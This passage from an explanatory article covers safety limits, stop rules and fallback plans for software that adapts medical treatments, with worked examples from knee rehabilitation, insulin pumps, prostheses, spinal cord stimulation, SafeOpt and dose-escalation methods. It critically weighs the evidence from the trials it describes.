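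6. Check by computer that every possible state has at least one permitted action or leads to the fallback plan.
7. Ask someone to try to reach a harmful plan using only permitted actions.

The second step has an established method, failure modes and effects analysis, which rates each risk by how severe it is, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it is to detect. *Development of VariLeg, an exoskeleton with variable stiffness actuation* describes its use for a walking device for people with paraplegia. Detection matters a great deal for this device because most of the users cannot feel pain in their legs, so a limit based on reported pain would not work for them.

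The result for the knee patient might look like this. The numbers are invented, and a surgeon and a physiotherapist would have to set the real ones.

| Kind of limit | Rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | At least 10 minutes a day | Physiotherapist, to prevent stiffness |
| Ceiling | At most 40 minutes a day until her next check-up | Surgeon's order |
| Largest change | Up by one level a week, down by any number | Physiotherapist |
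| Cumulative dose | At most 770 minutes in any three weeks until the check-up | Physiotherapist |
| Forbidden combination | No increase in a week when she starts a new exercise, such as stairs | Physiotherapist |
| Pain | At 5, no increase; at 6 or 7, at least one level lower | Clinic's fixed rule, adapted |
| Swelling | At most 20 minutes a day | Physiotherapist |
| Missing data | No increase without that Monday's scores | Designers |
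| Stop rule | Pain of 8 or more, a fall, fever, a leaking wound, or new pain or swelling in the calf | Surgeon |
| Fallback plan | 10 minutes of gentle bending a day until the physiotherapist has spoken to her; after a stop rule, no exercise until a clinician has assessed her | Surgeon and physiotherapist |

The highest level she may do is the lowest of several numbers:

highest permitted level = min(ceiling, last week's level + 1, limit for pain, limit for swelling, limit for the total).

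On her third Monday, she is at 30 minutes with a pain score of 4 and no swelling. The ceiling and the largest change both allow 40 minutes. She has done 350 minutes in the past two weeks, so the cumulative limit would allow up to 60 minutes a day. The software may therefore choose anything from 10 to 40 minutes, and it may explore 40.

On the fourth Monday, she is at 40 minutes, her pain is 5 and her knee is swollen. The swelling rule allows only 10 or 20 minutes. The rule works only if somebody records the swelling, so her weekly check needs a question about it.

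The sixth step of the procedure would find a gap in this table. If she is at 10 minutes and her pain is 6, the pain rule requires a lower level but the floor doesn't allow one. No action satisfies both rules, so the software must switch to the fallback plan. Including swelling only doubles the earlier table from 550 states to 1,100, so a program can easily find such conflicts.

The record must also show what the patient actually did. Suppose the software selects 50 minutes and a separate check reduces this to 40. If the record still shows 50, the software will treat that week's results as the effect of 50 minutes.

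Limits on difficulty can also stop a treatment from becoming too easy. In a pilot study described in *User-centered development of a personalized adaptive mirror therapy for upper-limb post-stroke rehabilitation*, the therapist made a virtual reality task easier when a patient's performance fell below 70% and harder when it rose above 90%.

### Why a step limit is not enough

A limit of one level a week still allows a patient to go from level 1 to level 5, or from 10 to 50 minutes a day, in four weeks.

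Suppose her pain is 3 after the week at level 1 and rises by one point with each level. With only the step limit, the software can raise her to level 5 when her pain is already 6, and a week later it is 7. With the pain rule added, she stays at level 3 (30 minutes) because her pain is 5 after the week there.

The pain rule isn't enough by itself either. If she takes strong painkillers and reports a pain score of 2 every week, the rule never applies. The ceiling still keeps her below 50 minutes, and the cumulative limit keeps her from doing 40 minutes for more than two weeks in a row.

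The same problem affects insulin. An increase of 5 units an hour is within the range that Frost and Harris kept, but three such increases in a row add 15 units an hour. They defined a decision at every glucose measurement, so this could happen quickly in a patient whose glucose is measured often.

A step limit should usually apply only to increases. If it also applied to decreases, the knee patient could drop only from 40 to 30 minutes, even with a swollen knee.

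### Stop rules and the fallback plan

A stop rule interrupts treatment whatever the software recommends, rather than narrowing its options as a limit does. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, therapists interrupted robot training if pain rose above 4 out of 10, blood pressure rose above 180 systolic or 110 diastolic, or the patient felt dizzy or had other adverse symptoms. These thresholds are specific to that treatment. A pain score of 5 may be common soon after a knee replacement, so the same pain threshold could interrupt exercise for many people who are recovering normally.

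False alarms add up in a large system. If a stop rule halts treatment unnecessarily in 2% of patient-weeks, 5,000 patients over 12 weeks will have 1,200 unnecessary stops. Staff who answer that many false alarms may start to ignore alarms. A stop rule for calf pain is probably still worth having, because calf pain after surgery can be a sign of a blood clot.

The fallback plan is the standard treatment the patient receives when the software stops or is stopped. Stopping treatment is often the wrong fallback. A person with type 1 diabetes whose pump stops delivering insulin can become dangerously ill within hours, and a patient in septic shock may die if vasopressors are stopped. Repeating the software's last recommendation is also risky, since that recommendation may be why the software was stopped.

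A good fallback plan needs no information from the part of the system that failed, and it has a time limit. Ten minutes of gentle bending is fine for the knee patient for two days, but her knee may stiffen if nobody calls and she does only this for a month.

### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

Automated insulin delivery is the best-tested example of software that repeatedly changes a treatment within limits. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers.

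One widely used algorithm, Control-IQ, predicts the glucose level 30 minutes ahead. It stops the background insulin when the prediction is below 70 mg/dL and may add a correction dose when the prediction is above 180 mg/dL, but no more than once an hour. If the pump loses the sensor signal, it returns to the background rate that the user and clinician programmed.

Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested this system in 168 people with type 1 diabetes in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. With Control-IQ, the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71%. The share remained at 59% in the comparison group, who used a sensor and a pump without this automation. The difference is more than two and a half hours a day.

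The iLet Bionic Pancreas adapts its own insulin dosing. The user enters only their body weight at the start, and the device then learns how much insulin they need as a background supply, to correct high blood glucose and to cover meals. Instead of counting carbohydrates, the user tells the device whether a meal is their usual size, larger or smaller.

*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Bionic Pancreas Research Group, 2022) assigned 219 people to the device and 107 to their usual care with a glucose sensor. After 13 weeks, average HbA1c, a blood measure of glucose over the past few months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. The adjusted difference was 0.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.6). Time spent with glucose below 54 mg/dL was about the same in both groups.

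This is strong evidence that software can adapt a risky treatment to each person and improve blood sugar control. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the adaptation, because the device also automated dosing, which many people in the comparison group did not have. There is less evidence about rare harm. Severe low blood sugar occurred 17.7 times per 100 person-years with the device and 10.8 times with usual care (p = 0.39). Over 13 weeks, that is roughly ten events with the device and three with usual care, too few to tell whether the device raises or lowers the risk.

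Insulin suits this approach unusually well because, unlike with the knee patient's exercise, the result of a dose appears within hours, a sensor measures it continuously, and the dangerous glucose levels are known.

### A powered knee

A powered knee prosthesis moves the joint with a motor and has to be adjusted for each user. *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions* (Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues, 2026) cites one approach to setting up a powered knee and ankle that required adjusting 24 of 140 settings for each user, which took up to five hours.

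Li, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Expedited Impedance Tuning of a Robotic Prosthesis for Personalized Gait Assistance*, used reinforcement learning to adjust a laboratory prosthesis. The knee applies a turning force, or torque, of

τ = K(θₑ − θ) − Cω,

where θ is the knee angle and ω is how fast it is changing. The stiffness K, the resting angle θₑ and the damping C are different in each of four phases of a stride, which makes 12 settings. After every four strides, the software compared the motion of the knee with that of people without an amputation and changed the settings slightly.

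Dangerous combinations of 12 settings are hard to predict, so the main safety limit applied to the motion of the knee. If the peak angle in any phase was more than 12 degrees from its target, the software returned to the starting settings. The experimenter had already confirmed that the person could walk with those settings, either by watching them walk without a handrail or by asking them. The 12-degree limit covers two standard deviations of the variation between people in normal walking.

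This reset is a fallback that takes effect while the person is still walking, but only after the knee has moved too far, so it suits errors that the person can recover from.

Four men took part, two of whom had an amputation above the knee. The researchers compared starting policies with one man from each group. Software that started from a policy trained on the man's own earlier data needed 28 to 43 adjustments, while software that started from a random policy needed 53 to 126. Each adjustment took four strides, so the slowest trained start took 172 strides and the slowest random start took 504. Learning from old data first therefore spared the men many strides on poor settings. Researchers also have to limit the total amount of walking to prevent fatigue, so participants in a later experiment with the same method, *Human-prosthesis cooperation*, walked in bouts of only 40 strides.

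Liu and colleagues then applied the method to a prosthetic knee already on sale. The software could change only four settings that prosthetists normally adjust, and could not alter the manufacturer's controller. Each setting had a scale from 0 to 1 and could change by no more than 0.15 at a time. The software made one change every six strides, so a setting could still cross its whole range in seven changes, or 42 strides.

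The starting policy came from 150 random changes tried on one man on a treadmill. Three other men, none with an amputation, then wore the prosthesis on an adapter and walked along a five-metre walkway in a safety harness. All four trials reached the target motion after 8 to 18 changes, which took 1.7 to 4.2 minutes of walking, and nobody fell.

One man stumbled in both of his trials, although every setting was within the permitted range. It is unclear whether the settings caused the stumbles. In one trial, his knee was about 14 degrees off target, enough to have triggered the reset in the earlier experiments. He recovered by the next change of settings, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the method copes well with stumbles. But he had two healthy legs, which made him more likely to recover than someone with an amputation, so his recovery is weak evidence that the device is safe for the people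 who would use it.

### CURATE.AI and the clinician's range

CURATE.AI, developed at the National University of Singapore, recommends drug doses from a patient's own results instead of a large database. It fits a simple curve to the doses a patient has had and the responses to them:

response = a + b × dose + c × dose².

The clinician sets the range of doses, and the software looks for the best dose within it. Suppose a cancer patient has had 80%, 90% and 100% of the standard dose, and a blood marker of the tumour fell by 12, 18 and 16 points. A curve fitted to these results peaks at a dose of 92.5%. If the clinician allows no more than 90%, the patient gets 90%, and the predicted fall in the marker is only a quarter of a point smaller than at the peak.

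Three results determine this curve exactly, so any measurement error changes its shape. If the last fall had been 20 points instead of 16, the best dose would be 100%. The clinician's range limits how far such an error can shift the dose, although it doesn't correct the error.

In the PRECISE CURATE.AI feasibility trial, Blasiak and colleagues tested the method in ten patients with advanced solid tumours who were taking the chemotherapy drug capecitabine. Clinicians accepted about 97% of the recommended doses, which shows that they were willing to use the recommendations. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show that patients did better. High acceptance is also easier to achieve when clinicians have already excluded every dose they would refuse.

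### Learning above a fixed controller

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame worn on a limb, and a wrong command can injure a joint in a fraction of a second. Designers therefore usually divide the control into layers. *Recent Advances in Sensor-Based Upper-Limb and Hand Exoskeletons for Post-Stroke Rehabilitation* (Borboni, Verzeletti and colleagues, 2026) describes three: the lowest controls the motors, the middle one makes the device yield when the patient's arm resists, and the highest sets the task and the amount of help.

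The review recommends that reinforcement learning work above a certified controller, for instance by adjusting the amount of help while the controller keeps the movement stable. This recommendation is a judgement, and the review found few arm exoskeletons that use reinforcement learning at all. Liu and colleagues' knee comes close to this arrangement, since the manufacturer's controller ran underneath the learned policy.

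*An adaptive hand exoskeleton rehabilitation training system* describes a device in which AI works at this upper level. The AI combines 33 measures of movement, muscle activity and task performance into one score, then uses that score to set how much the motors help and how difficult the virtual reality task is.

In other devices, a trained policy controls the force directly, within a fixed limit. The hip exoskeleton in *SMAT* (2026) multiplies the policy's output, between −1 and 1, by a preset torque limit. In trials with people, that limit was 10 or 15 newton metres, only part of the range used in training. The command can't exceed the limit even if the policy is wrong. But with a limit of 10 newton metres, it could still swing from −10 to 10 between two commands, a fiftieth of a second apart, unless something also limits the rate of change. An operator supervised the walking, and there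 was an emergency stop.

The software can also choose from a list that engineers prepared in advance. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020), six people without a disability walked in the Atalante exoskeleton, tried patterns from a pre-computed library and reported which they preferred. The learning algorithm only selected the next pattern, while a conventional controller moved the joints. Users decided when each walk started and ended.

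A controller can also check a movement before carrying it out and so prevent a dangerous one, which the prosthesis reset does not do. In *Enabling safe walking rehabilitation on the exoskeleton Atalante*, Brunet, Pétriaux and colleagues (2023) let patients speed up or slow down a step through their own effort. The controller repeatedly calculated the rest of the step and kept the centre of pressure within the area supported by the feet. Patients could shorten or lengthen a step's duration by up to 50%, and they took many steps without falling. The system used no machine learning, but a learned policy could run on top of such a controller.

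Software limits fail if the computer that enforces them freezes. The knee exoskeleton in *Development of an EMG-Controlled Knee Exoskeleton to Assist Home Rehabilitation* therefore also has switches that cut the power if a joint moves too far, and mechanical stops that block the joint even if the switches fail. *A Hierarchical FSM–BT Control Architecture for a Passive/Active Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* keeps the rules for responding to danger in a separate top layer, so that adding an exercise doesn't normally require changing them. So far, the researchers have tested this design only in software.

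Layers are harder to maintain when the learning system rewrites the controller. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote control code for an exoskeleton and revised it after trials with people. Muscle activity fell by 29% in the biceps and 35% in the triceps compared with wearing no exoskeleton. But Ma and colleagues also report that the system adapted poorly to unexpected situations. A physiotherapist can review a list of five exercise levels, but probably not new control code after each trial, so the limits on such a device would have to be outside the code the model can change.

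### SAFE_DTx

*SAFE_DTx* (Rim, 2026) applies a similar separation to digital therapeutics, treatments delivered by software, such as an app for depression. One module predicts how the patient will respond to each possible exercise over the next hours or days and estimates how certain each prediction is. A second module removes every option that breaks a rule set by medical experts and chooses the best of the rest.

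If the prediction is too uncertain, the system switches to the lowest-risk validated treatment and alerts a clinician. If a patient mentions suicidal thoughts, it can only call for human help. Clinicians can read and check these rules without understanding the predictive model.

The only evidence for it is a simulation of 100 patients with depression over 56 days. The system tried to maximise total engagement over that period, with a reward for each daily exercise a patient completed. Rim compared it with a fixed schedule and with a "greedy" policy that ignored safety.

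| Strategy | Exercises completed | Completion rate | Unsafe days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE_DTx | 1,146 | 88.8% | 0% |
| Greedy policy | 2,098 | 41.1% | 51.7% |
| Fixed schedule | 2,034 | 72.6% | 21.9% |

Rim writes that the system achieved greater total engagement than the other strategies, but the table shows that only its engagement rate was higher, and it had the fewest completed exercises of the three. Dividing the counts by the rates suggests that SAFE_DTx offered about 1,290 exercises, compared with about 2,800 on the fixed schedule. It may have avoided unsafe days largely by offering much less treatment. Rim also writes that the fixed schedule had no explicit safety incidents, although more than a fifth of its days were unsafe.

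The simulated patients had more stable moods under SAFE_DTx. But Rim wrote the rules for how they reacted, including a risk of a sharp drop in mood after too many exercises or overly intense ones. A system that limits the number and intensity of exercises does well under such rules. Rim says the results are illustrative and not evidence that the system helps patients.

### How a safe range fails

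A permitted action can still lead to harm. The knee patient's 40 minutes in the third week broke no rule, but her knee still swelled up. In the iLet trial, the most common adverse event with the device was high blood sugar after the tube or needle that delivers the insulin had failed. The software could order a permitted dose that never reached the body. A log of broken limits doesn't record such failures, so the clinic has to count flare-ups, falls and unplanned visits even when the software has followed every rule.

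Sensor failures are more dangerous in one direction than in the other. If a glucose sensor reads 180 when the true level is 80, a pump may add insulin to someone who needs none. The pump's limits don't help if they use the same wrong reading. Warning signs include a value that never changes, an impossible jump, or a gap in the readings. The knee patient's app could produce an unchanging value by filling in last week's pain score. If she only has to press "confirm", a score of 3 for five weeks in a row may mean that she has stopped reading the question. A missing or doubtful value should never count as normal, and an occasional check by another method, such as a finger-prick test or a phone call, can reveal errors that the readings alone don't show.

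Limits based on average patients may not suit unusual ones. *Integrating subject-specific workspace constraint and performance-based control strategy in robot-assisted rehabilitation* criticises arm robots that confine everyone to the same space, and proposes boundaries based on each person's own movement. The prosthesis experiments have a similar weakness. If a person walks most comfortably with a knee angle 13 degrees from the target, a limit of 12 degrees will keep returning the prosthesis to its starting settings, however well they walk. When one patient or group of patients repeatedly reaches the same limit, their clinician can check whether it is protecting them or is too strict. A limit that is too loose is harder to notice. A frail patient for whom 30 minutes is too much may never reach a ceiling of 40, so the log would not show a problem before she is hurt.

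Limits can also be so narrow that they leave little to personalise. Suppose the rules permit only one level on 80% of the knee patient's Mondays. Over 12 weeks, the software has a choice only two or three times, and her plan will be almost the same as under a fixed rule. Designers can detect this before the first patient starts by applying the rules to old records and counting the options left at each decision. If there is usually only one, the clinic could use the fixed rule and save the cost of the software. If it wants to widen the range instead, it should start with the limit that removes the most options and ask whoever set it what harm it prevents.

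## Methods for exploring inside the safe range

When the limits leave more than one option, the software needs a method for choosing among them that also produces useful data. Some methods control only how often the software chooses each option. Others estimate the harm an option could do and try it only if that estimate is low enough.

### Randomising with a floor and a ceiling

Suppose the knee patient's physiotherapist would accept either 30 or 40 minutes on her third Monday. So far, 30 minutes has averaged about 6, while the nine patients who did 40 minutes averaged 5, with a standard error of 2. If we treat the 6 as exact, there is a 31% chance that 40 minutes is truly better. *Thompson sampling*, a common method, would give her 40 minutes with that same probability.

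The odds change as results come in. Once 60 patients have done 40 minutes and their average reward is 4, the chance that 40 minutes is better drops to about 0.5%. The software would then choose 40 minutes for about one patient in 200 and learn almost nothing more about it.

*Bounded randomisation* sets a lowest and a highest probability for each permitted option, such as 10% and 90%. At every decision, the software takes four steps:

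1. It gives every option outside the safe range a probability of zero.
2. It calculates the probabilities it would prefer for the remaining options.
3. It raises any that are below the floor and lowers any that are above the ceiling, so that they still add up to 1.
4. It draws an option at random and records both the option and its probability.

With K permitted options and a floor f, a simple formula for the third step is

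p = f + (1 − K f) q,

where q is the preferred probability. If there are four options and the floor is 5%, an option with a preferred probability of 90% gets 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 77%. No option can get more than 85%, so this formula also sets a ceiling.

The recorded probabilities make it possible to analyse the results fairly later. Take the hospital whose surgery improved while the software was shifting patients towards 40 minutes, so that the plain averages wrongly favoured that level. The probability of 40 minutes was 0.5 for the first 100 patients, who averaged 5, and 0.8 for the next 100, who averaged 9. Dividing each patient's contribution by the probability of the level they got removes the error:

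30 minutes: (50 × 5/0.5 + 20 × 9/0.2) / (50/0.5 + 20/0.2) = 7

40 minutes: (50 × 5/0.5 + 80 × 9/0.8) / (50/0.5 + 80/0.8) = 7.

If every option has at least a 10% chance of being chosen, no patient's result counts more than ten times. If an option had a 0.5% chance, a result from it would count 200 times, so one unusual patient could determine the outcome of the comparison. An option with no chance of being chosen would produce no results to weight. *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* builds limits on these probabilities into an algorithm for health apps, and trials of these apps have applied such limits with real users.

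Even with correct weights, ordinary confidence intervals can mislead, because early results influenced the later odds. Statisticians have developed corrections, but these generally need a floor too.

The floor guarantees data, but only the list of permitted options protects the patient. If 40 minutes is 1 point worse, a 10% floor makes outcomes worse by a total of 50 points a year across 500 patients in her state. The 50 patients who do 40 minutes give an average with a standard error of about 0.85. A 1% floor would reduce that loss to 5 points but raise the standard error to 2.7. Once physiotherapists conclude from the results that 40 minutes is worse, someone has to take it off the list, because the floor would otherwise keep it in use indefinitely.

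The recorded probabilities also have to match the real ones. Suppose the software draws a 40-minute session with a recorded probability of 10%, but the physiotherapist cancels it whenever the knee looks irritated. The patients who do 40 minutes then have healthier knees than the rest, and weighting by the recorded 10% doesn't correct for that. It is better if she excludes the option before the draw, so that the software can record its probability as zero.

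### Dose escalation in cancer trials

Medicine used a form of safe exploration long before learning software existed. In a phase 1 cancer trial, doctors look for the highest dose at which the rate of severe side effects, called *dose-limiting toxicities*, is acceptable. Under the traditional "3+3" rule, three patients get the same dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and doctors raise it only if none of those three has a severe side effect. If two or more patients at a dose have severe side effects, doctors stop raising the dose.

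This rule uses only the results at the current dose. The *continual reassessment method*, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher introduced in 1990, uses all the results so far to update a curve that relates dose to risk. The next patient gets the dose whose estimated risk is closest to a target. Real trials use a continuous family of curves, but three are enough to show how it works. Suppose the target is 25%, and each curve is equally likely at the start:

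| Dose | Risk if patients tolerate the drug well | Risk if they tolerate it as expected | Risk if they tolerate it poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 35% |
| 3 | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 15% | 40% | 65% |

The average risk at dose 3 is 27%, which is the closest to the target, so the original method would give the first patient dose 3. Many clinicians found this too bold. Later versions usually start at the lowest dose and don't skip doses.

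Suppose three patients take dose 1 and three take dose 2, all without severe side effects. The "poorly tolerated" curve now has a probability of only 8%, and the next three patients get dose 3. Two of them have severe side effects. By Bayes' rule, the three curves now have probabilities of 4%, 60% and 36%. The estimated risk is 33% at dose 3 and 19% at dose 2. The method goes back to dose 2, because its estimated risk is closer to 25%.

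*Escalation with overdose control*, which Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed in 1998, limits the chance that the next dose is too high. It chooses the highest dose d for which

P(risk at dose d > target | results so far) ≤ α,

and α is often 25%. In the example, there is a 36% chance that patients tolerate the drug poorly, in which case the true risk at dose 2 is 35%. That exceeds the limit on overdosing, so the next patient gets dose 1. The two methods use the same data and the same curves, but overdose control weighs the bad case separately instead of averaging it with the good ones.

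Both methods assume that risk rises with the dose and that at least one of the curves is close to the true one. Side effects must also appear before the next patients start. If joint damage takes six weeks to show, a trial that increases the dose every three weeks will raise it twice before anyone sees the first case.

Both methods allow some harm. A target of 25% means that about one patient in four at the chosen dose has a severe side effect, which may be acceptable for advanced cancer but not for knee exercises. A target of 5% would make escalation slow, because even 20 patients in a row without a flare-up would be compatible with a true rate of 14%. These trials are also usually designed to find one dose for a whole group, whereas the knee software is meant to find the right level for each patient.

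### SafeOpt

*SafeOpt* tries an option only if the pessimistic estimate of its harm stays within a threshold. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015) for problems such as rehabilitation, where similar treatments are likely to have similar effects. Their rule sets a minimum for a desirable result, but a maximum for a harmful one works the same way. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023), an engineering paper, uses a maximum.

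Suppose the knee patient's average pain has to stay below 5 and the margin is two standard deviations. Level 3 is 30 minutes a day and level 4 is 40. The software has these estimates before and after five weeks at level 3:

| Level | Weeks at level 3 | Estimated pain | Standard deviation | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 3.8 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.9 | 4.2 + 2 × 0.9 = 6.0 |
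| 3 | 5 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.0 | 0.45 | 4.0 + 2 × 0.45 = 4.9 |

At first she may do level 3 but not level 4. After five weeks level 4 opens, although she has never tried it.

The software can do this because it assumes that her pain at the two levels is related. SafeOpt uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every option, and in which a result for one option also changes the estimates for similar ones. In this example, the two levels have a correlation of 0.95, and her weekly pain varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.5. Five weeks with an average of 3.66 remove five-sixths of the variance at level 3 and lower its estimate by 0.117. For level 4, this gives

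standard deviation = 0.9 × √(1 − 0.95² × 5/6) = 0.45

estimate = 4.2 − 0.95 × (0.9 / 0.5) × 0.117 = 4.0.

With a correlation of 0.8, the same five weeks of data would give a pessimistic estimate of about 5.3, and level 4 would stay closed. Her safety therefore depends on an assumption about how similar the levels are, which a few weeks of her data at one level can't test.

The original rule uses a maximum slope instead. If one more level can raise her pain by at most 0.8 points, the rule treats level 4 as safe once the pessimistic estimate for level 3 plus 0.8 is no more than 5. That sum is 5.6 at the start and 4.9 after five weeks, so the result here is the same. But if one more level can actually raise her pain by 1.5 points, the rule allows level 4 too early.

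The full method works as follows:

1. Clinicians name at least one option that is known to be safe.
2. The software estimates the benefit and harm of every option, with a margin for each.
3. It keeps only the options whose pessimistic estimate of harm is acceptable.
4. Among these, it marks the options that could still turn out to be the best, and those whose results could open new options.
5. It tries the marked option it is least certain about, then repeats the process from the second step.

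The fourth step matters because software that only looks for the best result may never test the options at the edge of the safe set. Sui and colleagues found in simulations that a simpler method, which always picked the safe option with the highest optimistic estimate, sometimes missed the best option for this reason. SafeOpt can also miss the best option if every path to it passes through unsafe ones.

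Under its assumptions, SafeOpt has a mathematical guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every option it tries is safe, where the designer chooses δ. But this requires a wider margin than two standard deviations. In the 2015 proof, the margin is √β standard deviations, with

β = 2B + 300 γ (ln(t/δ))³.

B limits how irregular the effects of the options may be, γ describes how much the data can reveal about them, and t counts the decisions. With B = 1, γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin at the tenth decision is more than 200 standard deviations, so the method would never allow a new option. A later proof for a related method gives a margin of B + σ√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))) standard deviations, where σ is the noise in the measurements. For the same values and σ = 0.5, that is about 2.6. The pessimistic estimate for level 4 would then be 5.2, and she would have to stay at level 3. A margin of two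 standard deviations may be sensible, but it doesn't come with the guarantee.

The limit also applies to her average pain, and some weeks will be worse than the average. With the estimates in the table, there is about a 7% chance that her pain in the first week at level 4 is above 5. The stop rules and the surgeon's ceiling therefore have to stay in place, and SafeOpt must never be able to lift the ceiling.

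### Spinal cord stimulation

The best-known medical use of these methods is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury. A surgeon implants a small array of electrodes, and the therapist chooses which of them to use. There are too many combinations to try them all, and some are painful. The result of each attempt appears within moments, so the software can learn much faster than it could from exercise, where results take weeks.

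In their 2015 work, Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on data from rats with spinal cord injuries, although they describe the test as an application to patients. The researchers had recorded muscle activity during 351 stimulations with 126 electrode settings, and SafeOpt chose among those recorded settings. It explored a large part of the safe settings, while a method without safety limits soon chose unsafe ones. The results show that SafeOpt works on real measurements, but no animal received a stimulation that it had chosen.

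*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) tested a variant, *StageOpt*, in a person with tetraplegia. StageOpt first expands the safe set and only then looks for the best option in it. This is practical in a clinic because the patient can begin by reporting only whether a stimulation is comfortable.

In 564 trials over ten weeks, the software chose patterns on a 32-electrode array to improve the patient's grip. For each pattern, the team searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths. Sui and colleagues report that the software used no unsafe pattern, and the physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400 trials, its patterns clearly scored better than the physicians' best choice.

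If the trials were independent, no unsafe pattern in 564 would mean a true rate below about 0.5% for this patient. It is little evidence about other patients, whose injuries and electrode positions differ. The comparison with the physicians is weaker evidence, because by the 400th trial the patient had probably been practising for about seven weeks, and practice alone may have improved the grip. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the patient's condition and response don't improve over time. This assumption fits rehabilitation poorly, since improvement is the aim. If a patient gets worse, the method can still treat an option as safe because of old results after it has become unsafe.

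*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) reports a later test, again in one patient, of using stimulation to activate particular muscles without activating others. The patient sat relaxed in a wheelchair while therapists supervised. Software first learned from 132 trials with typical settings, then chose the settings for 441 of the next 504 trials, and the therapist chose the rest. The researchers limited the electrode combinations to those that fitted clinical experience, so the software explored inside a range that people had set. Each stimulation lasted 0.8 seconds, and the researchers measured the muscles' immediate response, so the test doesn't show whether better-targeted stimulation helps a patient recover.

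These methods may do worse when a treatment has only a small effect. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* simulated treatments with effects typical of neurology and psychiatry. Standard methods performed poorly when effects were small because they kept testing the edges of the range, where estimates were least certain. In brain stimulation, the edge can mean the strongest current, and slightly too much current in the wrong place can cause a seizure. If the knee software keeps choosing the highest or lowest permitted level, the reason may be uncertainty at the edges rather than a benefit for the patient.

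### Constrained Markov decision processes

Like a contextual bandit, SafeOpt ignores how one week's exercise changes the next week's knee. The usual way to add safety to full reinforcement learning is a *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the formal name for a problem with states, actions and rewards in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost C for harm and a limit d on its expected total:

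choose π to maximise E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_H]

subject to E[C₁ + C₂ + … + C_H] ≤ d.

For the knee patients, C could be 1 in a week with a flare-up and 0 otherwise. With d = 0.3 over 12 weeks, a policy may cause an average of 0.3 flare-ups per patient.

One common way to solve the problem is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward for each unit of cost and adjust the penalty during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d)).

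If the current policy causes 0.5 flare-ups per patient and the step size η is 10, the penalty for each flare-up rises by 2 points. Training continues until the policy meets the limit. The policy may exceed the limit many times before then, which is harmless in a simulator but can harm patients if the software is learning on them.

The constraint's main weakness for medicine is that its expectation, E, averages over patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients average 0.1 flare-ups and the other 100, who are frail, average 2.1. The total is 90 + 210 = 300, or 0.3 per patient, so the policy meets the limit even though the frail patients average one flare-up every six weeks.

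The optimisation itself can produce this pattern. If a harder programme improves function by 6 points per extra flare-up in frail patients but only 2 in everyone else, the policy with the highest reward will give the harder programme to frail patients, and the permitted flare-ups will fall on them. A separate limit for each known group prevents this, but it doesn't protect patients whose frailty nobody recorded.

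Averages over time can also mislead. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, note that most safe reinforcement learning methods limit the expected total cost or check for violations only at decision times. Both approaches can miss a patient who deteriorates and recovers between two checks.

Three papers from 2026 offer partial answers to these problems. None of them tested its method on patients.

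### Counting patients who do worse

Li and colleagues, whose harm rate estimates the share of patients who do worse than they would have under another treatment, also built it into the learning process. Their software first adjusts each recorded outcome,

adjusted reward = outcome − β × harm rate,

and then learns from the adjusted data with a form of Q-learning. A higher β makes it more cautious. They show that a suitable β gives the same policy as an explicit limit on the expected total harm rate.

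In the earlier example, 40 minutes averaged 8 points and 30 minutes averaged 6. If a patient's two possible results are uncorrelated, the harm rate of 40 minutes is 41%. With β = 5, the adjusted reward for 40 minutes is then 8 − 5 × 0.41 = 5.95, just below the 6 points for 30 minutes, so the software recommends 30 minutes. If the correlation is 0.9, the harm rate falls to 23% and the adjusted reward rises to 6.85, so the software recommends 40 minutes. The clinic should therefore check which recommendations depend on the assumed correlation.

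Li and colleagues tested the method on simulations and on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with 60 monthly measurements each, although they call the use of these records a real-world application. With β = 5 and a correlation of zero, the estimated harm rate was 0.08, compared with 0.27 for a policy that ignored harm, but the average outcome was also lower, at 5.1 compared with 6.1. Both policies scored better than the treatment in the records, which had an outcome of 3.3 and a harm rate of 0.38.

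These figures come from off-policy evaluation that weights each month separately, so they don't account for how patients' conditions would differ if the new policy had treated them from the start. The comparison policies' harm rates are also identical for all three correlations the researchers tried, although the formula depends on the correlation. The results therefore don't show how much the assumed correlation matters.

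The limit on the total harm rate is also an average over patients. It counts patients who do worse, even when other patients' gains outweigh their losses, but it can still allow most of the harm to fall on one group.

### Comparing with standard care

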